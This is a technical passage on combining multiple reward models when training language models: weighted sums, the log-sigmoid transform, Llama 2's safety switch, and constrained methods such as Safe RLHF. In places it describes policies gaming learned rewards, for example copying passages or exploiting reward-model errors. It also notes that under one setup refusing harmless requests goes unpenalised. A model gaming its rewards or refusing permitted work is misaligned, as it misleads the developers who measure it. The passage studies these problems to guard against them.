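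Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty still gives some probability to lower-scoring summaries. If the starting policy writes the three summaries equally often, training on the plain sum at β = 1 gives an optimal policy that writes A and B about 35% of the time each and C about 29%. At β = 0.1, C's share falls to 6%. No positive weights can raise C above its original share of one third, because the average of A's and B's rewards is always higher than C's reward.

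Whether this is a fault depends on whether the developer cares about average scores or the quality of each summary. A policy that wrote A half the time and B half the time would average 1 on both qualities, which is better than a policy that always wrote C. But each reader would get a summary with either an invented detail or a missing point. A non-linear rule, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would rank C first.

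*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) argues that the limit is serious for averages too. It claims that the qualities depend on a policy's parameters in such a complicated way that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs, and proposes changing the weights during training. If a policy could assign any probabilities to its responses, its average scores could never form a dent, because mixing two policies reaches every point on the line between them. The argument therefore depends on what a particular network can learn. Work outside language models suggests the problem can be mild. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), which covers editing trained networks to meet new requirements, found that a method that can reach dents produced a front much like that of a weighted sum, although the sum needed more combinations of weights to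 cover it.

Training can also fail to find the best policy for a given set of reward weights. Ghari and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the equally weighted sum of their three rewards for Reddit summaries. It scored lower on all three than a policy made by repeatedly training a separate copy for each reward and merging the copies. A policy that maximised the sum could not score lower than another policy on every reward, so the problem is probably the training rather than the weights. The researchers scored both policies with the reward models used in training, not with human judges.

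### Three reward models for question answering

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy on a weighted sum of three reward models, varied the weights, and removed each model in turn. The task was to answer questions with more than one reasonable answer, using supplied Wikipedia passages. One example asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the year Robert Borden retired and Arthur Meighen succeeded him.

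The starting policy was a T5 model fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered another 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, and paid workers marked the errors. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also marked passage sentences containing information the answer should have included, and wrote a corrected answer. Irrelevant or repetitive text made up 76% of the marked errors, and three quarters of the answers were incomplete.

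Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant 83% of the time, whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because two workers who each called three quarters of answers incomplete at random would agree 62% of the time.

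The same workers also compared pairs of answers by overall quality so that Wu and colleagues could train an ordinary preference model. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, compared with about 15 minutes for writing an answer from scratch.

The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error and let it judge the length of text on which workers had agreed:

| Reward model | Judges each | Output | Accuracy |
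|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Bradley-Terry score | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | Whole answer | Bradley-Terry score | 57.2% |

Wu and colleagues take the last row as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific fault. The fairest comparison is with the completeness model, because both models predict which of two answers is better and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. However, the researchers built the completeness pairs automatically, by matching sampled answers and the workers' corrected answers to sentences in the passages, and such labels may be easier to predict than people's choices. The factuality figure should be compared with a baseline of about 68%, because that share of the labelled training sentences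 had no factual error and a model that marked every sentence as correct would be right about that often.

The relevance model tended to make mistakes on background information, which workers sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. The factuality model often misjudged sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages, so a policy could gain reward by copying the passages instead.

During training, each reward arrives at the end of the text it judges. Write $a_t$ for the token at position $t$, $s_t$ for everything before it, and $T_j^k$ for the position where the $j$-th piece of text judged by model $k$ ends. The reward for token $a_t$ is

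$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \; - \; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when a piece of text ends at that token and 0 otherwise. The second term is the KL penalty, applied at each token. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence answer to whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence wrongly states that it takes longer, and scores 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality. The second correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there, and scores 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for factuality. The whole answer also scores 0.3 for completeness, which brings the total to 0.9. With only a single score for the whole answer, the policy's training signal would not have indicated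 which sentence was wrong.

This arrangement adds another hidden weight, since an answer with four sentences receives four factuality rewards but only one for completeness. It may also encourage longer answers. After training, the factuality model gave 81.6% of sentences a positive reward, so sentences received an average of $0.5 \times (0.816 - 0.184) = 0.32$ from that model. The relevance model gave a positive reward to only about half of what it scored, so its average reward was close to zero.

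### What people thought of the answers

Workers then assessed answers to 200 test questions. The policy trained on the three reward models made fewer factual errors than the starting policy, the policy trained on overall preferences, and a T5 model fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. It also wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text than the starting policy and the preference-trained policy. The preference-trained policy made fewer factual errors than the starting policy but wrote more irrelevant or repetitive text.

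Workers judged the three-model policy more complete than the preference-trained one for 19.5% of questions and less complete for 9.5%, with ties on the rest. They rated its overall quality higher for 30.5% and lower for 24.5%. With 200 questions, the difference in completeness is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in overall quality easily could be.

The two policies differed in the qualities judged, the type of label and how often they received rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weighted sum. Frequent rewards can help on their own. In a separate experiment on reducing toxic language, Wu and colleagues used the same classifier to score either the whole text or each new sentence. The average worst toxicity score among four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with whole-text rewards, and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

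### Changing one weight

To see what the weights did, the researchers changed only the weight on relevance:

| Relevance weight | Text judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |

Lowering the relevance weight made answers longer, more complete and more factual. Asked when France joined the American Revolution, the policy with the highest relevance weight described French supplies and the treaty of 1778. The policy with the middle weight added that Britain declared war on France four days after learning of France's recognition of the United States. The policy with the lowest weight also named the treaties that had brought this about. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found this general pattern in 24.

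They also removed each reward model in turn. These figures come from the development questions, so they differ slightly from those above:

| Reward models used | Text judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
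| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it described the accident and the salvage, then gave the total cost twice. Without the factuality model, it answered directly but often made things up. It gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the Costa Concordia, although the passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. Without the completeness model, its answers were short and mostly factual but left out useful context.

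Factuality and completeness therefore tended to rise together, and to fall as relevance rose. This was probably because copying from the passages is a safe way to be both accurate and thorough, and of the three qualities only relevance discourages it. But removing the relevance model made the answers more complete and less factual. In Roit and colleagues' one-sentence news summaries, by contrast, the policy had become more factual partly by leaving details out. A developer can't assume that qualities that conflict in one task will also conflict in another.

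The scores in both tables come from the reward models used in training, so some of the changes may reflect those models' errors. For example, if the factuality model scores paraphrases too low, it will overstate the accuracy gained from longer, copied answers.

*MaxIM* (2026) gives a more recent example of the effect of removing rewards, using a model that updates its summary as new text arrives. On a set of chatbot conversations, the share of outputs containing contradictions rose from 4.27% with all the rewards to 6.48% with only the reward for containing enough information. The paper attributes the rise to speculative claims, which can earn reward for seeming informative when no other reward checks their consistency.

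### Giving unreliable ratings less weight

Wu and colleagues chose their weights by trial. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, calculate them from the ratings themselves. They had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters rate responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and trained a reward model with one output per rule. They then measured how evenly each rule's ratings were spread, using entropy:

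$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that receive rating $z$ under rule $k$. Entropy is highest when every rating is equally common, and zero when all responses get the same one. Across the ten rules, entropy had a correlation of −0.84 with accuracy in predicting people's choices on Bai and colleagues' data, and −0.96 on another safety dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that evenly spread ratings resemble random guesses, and they give such rules less weight:

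$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how strongly entropy affects the weights, and Li and colleagues set it to 2. Suppose one rule spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 5, and another gives a 5 to 80% of responses and each of the other four ratings to 5%. Their entropies are 1.61 and 0.78. If these were the only two rules, the first would get a weight of 0.40 and the second 0.60.

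The method reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety tasks in RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one task with questions a model should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different underlying model, the method scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%, but random weights also beat equal ones, at 80.6%.

Part of the gain may come from correcting for scale. In the two-rule example, the first rule's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.41 and the second's 1.12, so equal weights would give the first rule more influence. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with standardised scores.

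Entropy is also an unreliable guide outside their setting. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight, though its ratings don't distinguish between responses. If half of all summaries contained an invented detail, a perfect yes-or-no detector of invented details would have the highest entropy possible for two ratings. Li and colleagues' proof covers a rule that does not rate better responses higher, and such a rule deserves little weight whatever its entropy. Their experiments tested how well the reward model ranks responses and did not train a policy. A developer with human labels can measure each model's accuracy directly and has less need to use entropy as a substitute.

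### Precision and recall with a charge for length

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, use a sum of three terms to train a 2-billion-parameter summariser for AI agents. An agent that works through a long task builds up a long record of earlier steps, and a summary of that record is cheaper to read. To score a summary $S$, the researchers hide about half of the original record and have a second model, which they do not train, reconstruct the $n$ hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text. A language model then compares each reconstruction with the original. Recall is the share of the hidden content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward is

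$$R(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\text{recall}_i + \text{precision}_i\big) - \lambda \, \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $|S|$ is the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. Recall corresponds roughly to completeness and precision to factuality, and the charge for length discourages padding as Wu and colleagues' relevance model did.

All three terms have natural scales, which makes their weights easier to interpret than weights on Bradley-Terry scores. At λ = 0.1, a summary that uses the whole length allowance rather than half loses an extra 0.05 of reward, and must recover another 5% of the hidden content to offset it. This value of λ worked best of the four tested, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. Too small a penalty made the summaries needlessly long, and too large a penalty made them drop useful information.

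Changing the quality measure mattered at least as much as changing the weight λ. With the reconstruction reward, agents that used the summaries scored 0.48 on a web-research benchmark, compared with 0.52 for agents that kept the full record. The score fell to 0.45 when the researchers doubled λ, and to 0.41 when they kept the length penalty but had a language model judge the summary directly.

The reward is still computed from the reconstruction, not the summary, so an invented detail in the summary is not penalised if the second model does not use it. Adding precision and recall also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other, as any sum does. A recall of 0.9 with a precision of 0.5 gives 1.4 before the length penalty, more than the 1.36 for a summary that reaches 0.68 on both.

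### Choosing weights by small sweeps

The right weights depend on how much a system's users value each quality, so a developer cannot determine them from the reward models alone. The developer can try several settings, compare the resulting policies and choose one. Trying five values for each ratio between weights takes 5 runs for two qualities, 25 for three and 125 for four, so it helps to keep the number of qualities small and to do the first comparisons without training.

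For those first comparisons, the developer can reuse the responses sampled to measure disagreement between the reward models, and standardise their scores. Simple arithmetic then gives the winning response under any set of weights. Reading the winners at five or six settings will often rule out most of the range. It is also worth counting the responses that, like summary C, lie on the Pareto front but do not win under any weights. The sampled responses can't show what the policy will write after training, so the most promising settings still need short training runs.

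In those runs, the weights should add up to the same total. Otherwise, a larger weight also makes the reward stronger relative to the KL penalty, and the developer can't separate the two effects. Wu and colleagues' three settings had totals of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, a difference probably too small to explain their results. They found the middle setting by fixing the factuality weight at 0.5 and trying values between 0 and 0.5 for the other two. They kept the combination that balanced the three rewards and under which all three rose during training.

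Evenly spaced weights seldom produce evenly spaced results. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the completeness score by 0.37, but lowering it to 0.2 added only 0.10. *SURF* (2026) treats this uneven sampling of the Pareto front as a general property of weighted sums and proposes a correction. For a small sweep, it is enough to start with three settings and place the next run between the two whose results differ most.

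A larger weight may also have little effect. According to *GDPO*, a policy often concentrates on a reward that is much easier to raise than the others, whatever the weights. If doubling the weight on factuality barely changes the number of invented details, the developer should check whether the factuality model detects them at all before doubling the weight again.

People, or a reward model not used in training, should judge the resulting policies, because increasing the weight on a training reward will usually raise that reward whether or not the responses improve. The prompts used to choose the weights should also be separate from those in the final test. Li and colleagues warn that some earlier work chose weights using the same benchmark on which it reported results.

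Sometimes a small change in the weights shifts the results from thorough summaries with invented details to accurate summaries with gaps, and no weights in between favour summaries that are reasonably thorough and accurate. If such summaries appear among the samples but never get the highest total score, trying more weights in between will not help, and the developer needs a rule other than a sum.

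## Requiring every quality to be good enough

In a weighted sum, enough extra completeness can make up for any loss of factuality. A developer who wants every summary to be acceptably complete and factual needs a rule that limits this trade-off. One such rule rewards a response for its chance of being good on every quality. Others use the lowest score as the reward, or set a minimum standard for one quality and maximise another.

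### The log-sigmoid method

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good on some quality if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. Their reward takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose a reference for each quality and score it with that quality's reward model.
2. Subtract the reference's score from the response's score. Call the difference on quality $i$ $z_i$.
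3. Take the logarithm of the logistic function of each difference, $\log \sigma(z_i)$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and σ does not stand for a standard deviation.
4. Add the results.

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i(x,y_i^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The second step also removes the arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, which would otherwise distort the third step.

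The sum has an exact meaning. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(z_i)$ is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference on quality $i$, which is the chance that the response is good on that quality. If the judgements on different qualities are independent, the chance that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

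$$R(x,y) = \log P(\text{good on every quality} \mid x, y)$$

The logarithm also suits how training uses rewards. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, and at β = 1 this factor is the chance that the response is good on every quality. By Bayes' rule, sampling from the optimal policy is then equivalent to sampling from the starting policy and keeping only the responses that people judge good on every quality. A smaller β raises the chance to the power $1/\beta$, which favours the best responses more strongly.

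Summaries A, B and C, which no weighted sum could put in the right order, show the effect. Relative to the reference, A scored 3 and −1 on the two qualities, B scored −1 and 3, and C scored 0.9 on both. The calculation requires unstandardised differences in Bradley-Terry scores, because dividing by a standard deviation would change the probabilities. The last column assumes that the starting policy writes all three summaries equally often and that β = 1.

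| Summary | Good on completeness | Good on factuality | Good on both | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, with an invented detail | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 25% |
| B: accurate, but omits a main point | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 25% |
| C: decent on both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 50% |

At β = 0.1, the policy would write C more than 99% of the time. Making A more complete would barely help, because A's chance of being good on both qualities cannot exceed its 27% chance of being good on factuality.

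Wang and colleagues give a similar example. One response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on the sum leaves the odds of one response relative to the other unchanged. Training on the transformed rewards raises the odds of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of 1.8.

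### Diminishing returns

The transformation also reduces how much a policy gains from improving a response that is already good. Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so training on raw scores at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 10. After the transformation, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

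A small increase in a raw score raises the transformed reward by $1 - \sigma(z)$ times that increase. For summary A this multiplier is 0.05 for completeness and 0.73 for factuality, so a small improvement in factuality raises the reward about 15 times as much as an equal improvement in completeness. For summary B the multipliers are reversed. The method therefore acts like a weighted sum whose weights change with each response, with the largest weight on the weakest quality.

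This depends on choosing a sensible reference. When rewards are far below the reference, $\log \sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so the method is nearly the same as a plain sum. If the reference in the example were five points better on both qualities, A and B would again rank above C. If the reference is too poor, nearly every response counts as good and the policy has little left to learn.

### When the judgements are not independent

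The derivation assumes that, for a given prompt and response, judgements of different qualities are independent. Completeness and factuality can still be strongly correlated across summaries, as long as knowing that a reader found a given summary complete does not help predict whether that reader finds it factual.

The assumption can easily fail. Suppose a summary leaves out a main point and gets a date wrong. Half of its readers know the subject and notice both faults, while the other half accept the summary on both counts. The summary then has a 50% chance of being good on each quality and also a 50% chance of being good on both, but the formula gives 25% for both. Raters who let a general impression influence every answer cause the same error.

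However the two qualities depend on each other, the true chance of being good on both lies between $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. This range is 0.22 to 0.27 for A and B, and 0.42 to 0.71 for C. C therefore comes first in this example even if the qualities are far from independent. When the ranges overlap, the ranking may change with the dependence between the qualities.

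A more common problem in practice is that two reward models partly measure the same thing. If a developer added a second factuality model that agreed with the first, summary A's 27% chance of being good enough on factuality would be counted twice, and multiplying 27% by itself gives about 7%. Developers should therefore combine models that measure the same quality into one score before applying the transformation.

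### Testing the method on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a separate 220-million-parameter T5 reward model for each quality, and used PPO with a range of KL penalties to train a small version of PaLM 2.

They began with one quality at a time. For harmlessness, they used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal isn't a useful standard for helpfulness, so for that quality they used the 85th percentile of the scores of the starting policy's own responses. To avoid sampling 64 responses for every new prompt, they trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then calculated the percentile from a normal distribution.

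Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on the raw score at every KL divergence, according to both a larger T5 reward model and a prompted version of PaLM 2. Scores were also more tightly clustered for policies trained on the transformed reward, with fewer very low or suspiciously high ones. Two faults became much rarer: writing answers as lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues had also seen, and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

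Both parts of the transformation were necessary. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it only shifts the scores by a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse helpfulness results than training on raw scores.

The researchers lowered the references when combining the two qualities, because a policy that has to satisfy both is less likely to reach a high standard on either. For best-of-*n*, they used the starting policy's median score on each quality. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. Raising a quality's reference makes it harder to satisfy and so gives it more influence, much as raising its weight would in a weighted sum.

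The transformed rewards again did better than a weighted sum, in both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. The two scores of a typical response were also closer together, whereas the sum often produced responses that were strong on one quality and weak on the other. The advantage already appeared in best-of-*n* and after light training, where there is little reward hacking, so it probably came from requiring responses to be good on both qualities. After heavier training, reward hacking hurt the weighted sum and the gap widened.

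The researchers tried nine weights for the weighted sum and reported the best, which favoured the weighted sum. But their measure of success favoured their own method, because they counted a response as a success if it beat the starting policy's median on both qualities, which is almost exactly what the transformed reward encourages. The evaluator was also trained on the same preference data as the reward models. All the models are small by current standards, and the policy trained only on prompts from the helpfulness data, so its training included few requests meant to provoke harm.

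### Taking the lowest score

A simpler rule gives each response the lowest of its scores, measured relative to the reference. Ensembles use the same rule to guard against errors in the reward models, but here it guards against real weaknesses in the response. Under this rule, A and B each score −1 and C scores 0.9, so at β = 1 the optimal policy produces C 77% of the time.

The minimum depends only on the weakest quality. A summary with 3 for completeness and 0.9 for factuality would get the same reward as C, although it is better on one quality and no worse on the other. Under the log-sigmoid method, it has a 68% chance of being good on both, compared with 51% for C. The minimum also has no diminishing returns. Even when every score is high, raising the lowest by one point still multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 at β = 1, and the policy can keep exploiting the reward models' errors.

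It matters whether the developer takes the minimum reward for each response or the minimum of the policy's average rewards. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which an opponent chooses the weights on up to ten rewards to make the policy score as badly as possible. The method finds those worst-case weights and then the best policy for them, steering the model as it writes instead of retraining it. It improved the worst of the rewards compared with the baselines tested.

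But once the opponent's weights settle, the policy maximises an ordinary weighted sum. In the three-summary example the worst-case weights are equal, so the policy still writes C less than a third of the time. Maximising the lowest average score keeps the policy from neglecting any quality overall, but the policy can still give an individual reader summary A.

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

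Meta used a switch for its Llama 2 chat models, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained a safety model with scores $R_s$ and a helpfulness model with scores $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, and tagged the prompts that might draw out an unsafe response. The reward was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

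Meta then converted this number back to an unbounded score and standardised it, to keep it in proportion to the KL penalty.

If an answer's safety score is below 0.15, the switch leaves its helpfulness out of the reward. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe responses scored that low. On a prompt without a tag, the policy would get the full helpfulness reward for the other 45%.

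The two models were less specialised than their names suggest. On safety pairs, the safety model picked the preferred response 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was larger on helpfulness pairs, with the safety model at 56.2% and the helpfulness model at 63.2%. Both were far more accurate when labellers had rated one response significantly better. On safety pairs of this kind, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time.

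A switch can also reward the policy for making an answer less safe. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05, which gives it a reward of 0.05. If the policy makes the answer slightly less safe, so that the safety score falls to 0.14, the reward rises to 0.14. This may be rare, because the answer must be both nearly useless and nearly unsafe. On tagged prompts, as with DeepSeek's safety prompts, refusing a harmless request doesn't reduce the policy's reward.

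### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Instead of switching between rewards, a developer can maximise one and require another to reach a given average. For summaries, the aim might be to maximise completeness, less the KL penalty, while keeping average factuality at or above a floor $b$. The usual way to train for this is to add the constrained reward with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust λ as training goes on:

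$$R = r_{\text{complete}} + \lambda \, r_{\text{factual}} \qquad\qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda + \alpha\,(b - \bar r_{\text{factual}})\big)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{factual}}$ is the policy's current average factuality reward, and α sets the size of each adjustment to λ. While the average is below the floor, λ rises and training puts more weight on factuality. Once it is above the floor, λ falls, stopping at zero if the constraint is no longer needed.

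In the three-summary example, let β = 1, with equal starting probabilities and a floor of 0, so that summaries must be at least as factual as the reference on average. With λ = 0, the optimal policy produces the thorough but inaccurate summary A 88% of the time, and its average factuality is −0.73. This is below the floor, so the multiplier λ rises until the average reaches 0, at about λ = 0.62.

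At that point the policy writes A 62% of the time, B 13% and C 25%. It meets the constraint, yet most of its summaries contain an invented detail, because B's very high factuality scores and C's decent ones make up for A's low ones. Once λ has settled, the reward is an ordinary weighted sum with the usual limits, although the developer did not have to choose the weight.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this method for language models. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Pairs of workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

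Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model gives higher scores to more harmful responses. A constraint needs a score with a fixed zero, and the Bradley-Terry model does not have one, so they used the safety labels to set it. For each labelled response, they added a loss of $-\log \sigma(s\,C)$, where $C$ is the cost and $s$ is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This amounts to comparing each response with an imaginary one that has zero cost and lies on the border between safe and unsafe. A cost of 0 then means a 50% chance that a response is harmful, and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

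Ideally, the researchers would have required a cost of at most zero for every response. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and constrained the average cost instead. Their multiplier changes by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, (\bar C - c)$$

where $\bar C$ is a moving average of the cost and $c$ is the highest average allowed. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost two points over the limit raises λ by about 8% in one update. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

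Over three rounds, the share of responses to the test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B, the model it started from. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the constraint, since the researchers also collected new preference data in each round and, from the second round, added prompts that had made the previous model respond harmfully.

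A more direct test compared Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged the results. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and the middle values of 1 and 2 also did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, fixing the weight at the multiplier's final value should give the same optimal policy. The advantage must therefore come either from finding a value between those tested or from changing the weight during training.

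### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A constraint on average cost lets safe responses offset unsafe ones, just as a sum of rewards lets one quality offset another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If a policy answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5, its average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

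They replaced the cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so that a very safe response earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. During training, safe responses count only towards helpfulness, while unsafe ones also carry the penalty. The number of unsafe responses then fell, even for the model that had already met the average constraint.

The drawback is that the average of $\max(C,0)$ can never be negative, so the basic update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. Even occasional false alarms from the cost model keep it rising. A developer needs to cap the multiplier or allow a small amount of violation.

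Another remedy is to count violations without measuring their size. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) assigns 1 to a response that breaks a rule and 0 to one that does not, so the average is the rate of violations. A limit such as 1% is easier to choose and explain than a minimum average score of −3. If a developer allowed at most 10% of summaries to be less factual than the reference, the policy in the three-summary example would write A 10% of the time, B 12% and C 78%. Unlike the floor on the average score, this constraint strongly favours C.

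Girgis and colleagues also found that some training algorithms distort the effect of the multipliers. Many current algorithms rescale the combined reward within each group of responses to a prompt, so changing one multiplier alters the influence of every other term. Rescaling each term before applying the multipliers made training more stable. The tests covered a grid game, a driving simulator and maths problems, so it is unclear how well the method works with learned models of human preference.

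### Stopping before a reward model becomes misleading

The constraints described so far set a standard that a policy must reach. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) also use constraints to stop a policy from over-optimising a reward model. They call the score at which over-optimisation begins that reward model's proxy point.

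They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much a reply's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They used an average of other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety in place of human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, and its peak marked the proxy point.

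The two rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to the results from all their runs to find the best pair of scores. This pair differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, and policies trained to reach it did better than those trained to reach the separate peaks.

They tried four ways of using the proxy points:

| Method | What training aims for | Requirement for each reward |
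|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the starting policy | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the starting policy | Exactly its proxy point |
| All-PPO | High rewards | No more than its proxy point |
| PPO-SAT | Rewards near their proxy points, with fixed weights | None |

The exact requirement allows a multiplier to become negative, so training can push an excessive score back down. ξ-PPO and μ-PPO did best, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end, perhaps because μ-PPO let the intent score drift past its proxy point. Both beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. ξ-PPO also held up better when they trained three times as long. All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods, and Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

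Setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high reduced quality. High thresholds were a particular problem because the policy kept training towards scores it should not have reached. Finding the right thresholds requires a good measure of true quality, which a developer could also use to stop training early. The method's advantage over early stopping is that it gives each reward model its own stopping point. The researchers also developed a way to search for thresholds within a single training run, by checking true quality from time to time and moving the thresholds towards better results. They tested this search with only two rewards, for which the range of possible thresholds was small.

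### Changes in newer constrained methods

Training a policy and its multipliers together can be unstable, because each responds to the other with a delay. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticised Safe RLHF for this instability. Moskovitz and colleagues saw multipliers stay high after the policy had met the constraints, and reduced the problem by giving past updates less influence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated their method with a learned reward model. It traced similar delays to the smooth function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1, and replaced that function with a simple cut-off at those values.

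*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty for violations. This removes the source of the instability, but the developer has to choose a weight again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers and changes how they update. Standard theory guarantees only that the average of the policies seen during training approaches the solution, which is of little use to a developer who wants to release the last one. The paper proves that the final policy approaches the solution under its new method.

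Other methods train directly on preference pairs, subject to constraints. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) combines DPO with a multiplier. In its experiment, the multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and fell afterwards, and a looser limit gave more helpful but less harmless responses. This adaptive stage took only 20 training steps, but it started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one objective subject to lower bounds on the others, and needs no reward scores. Its tests used models with 1.3 billion parameters.

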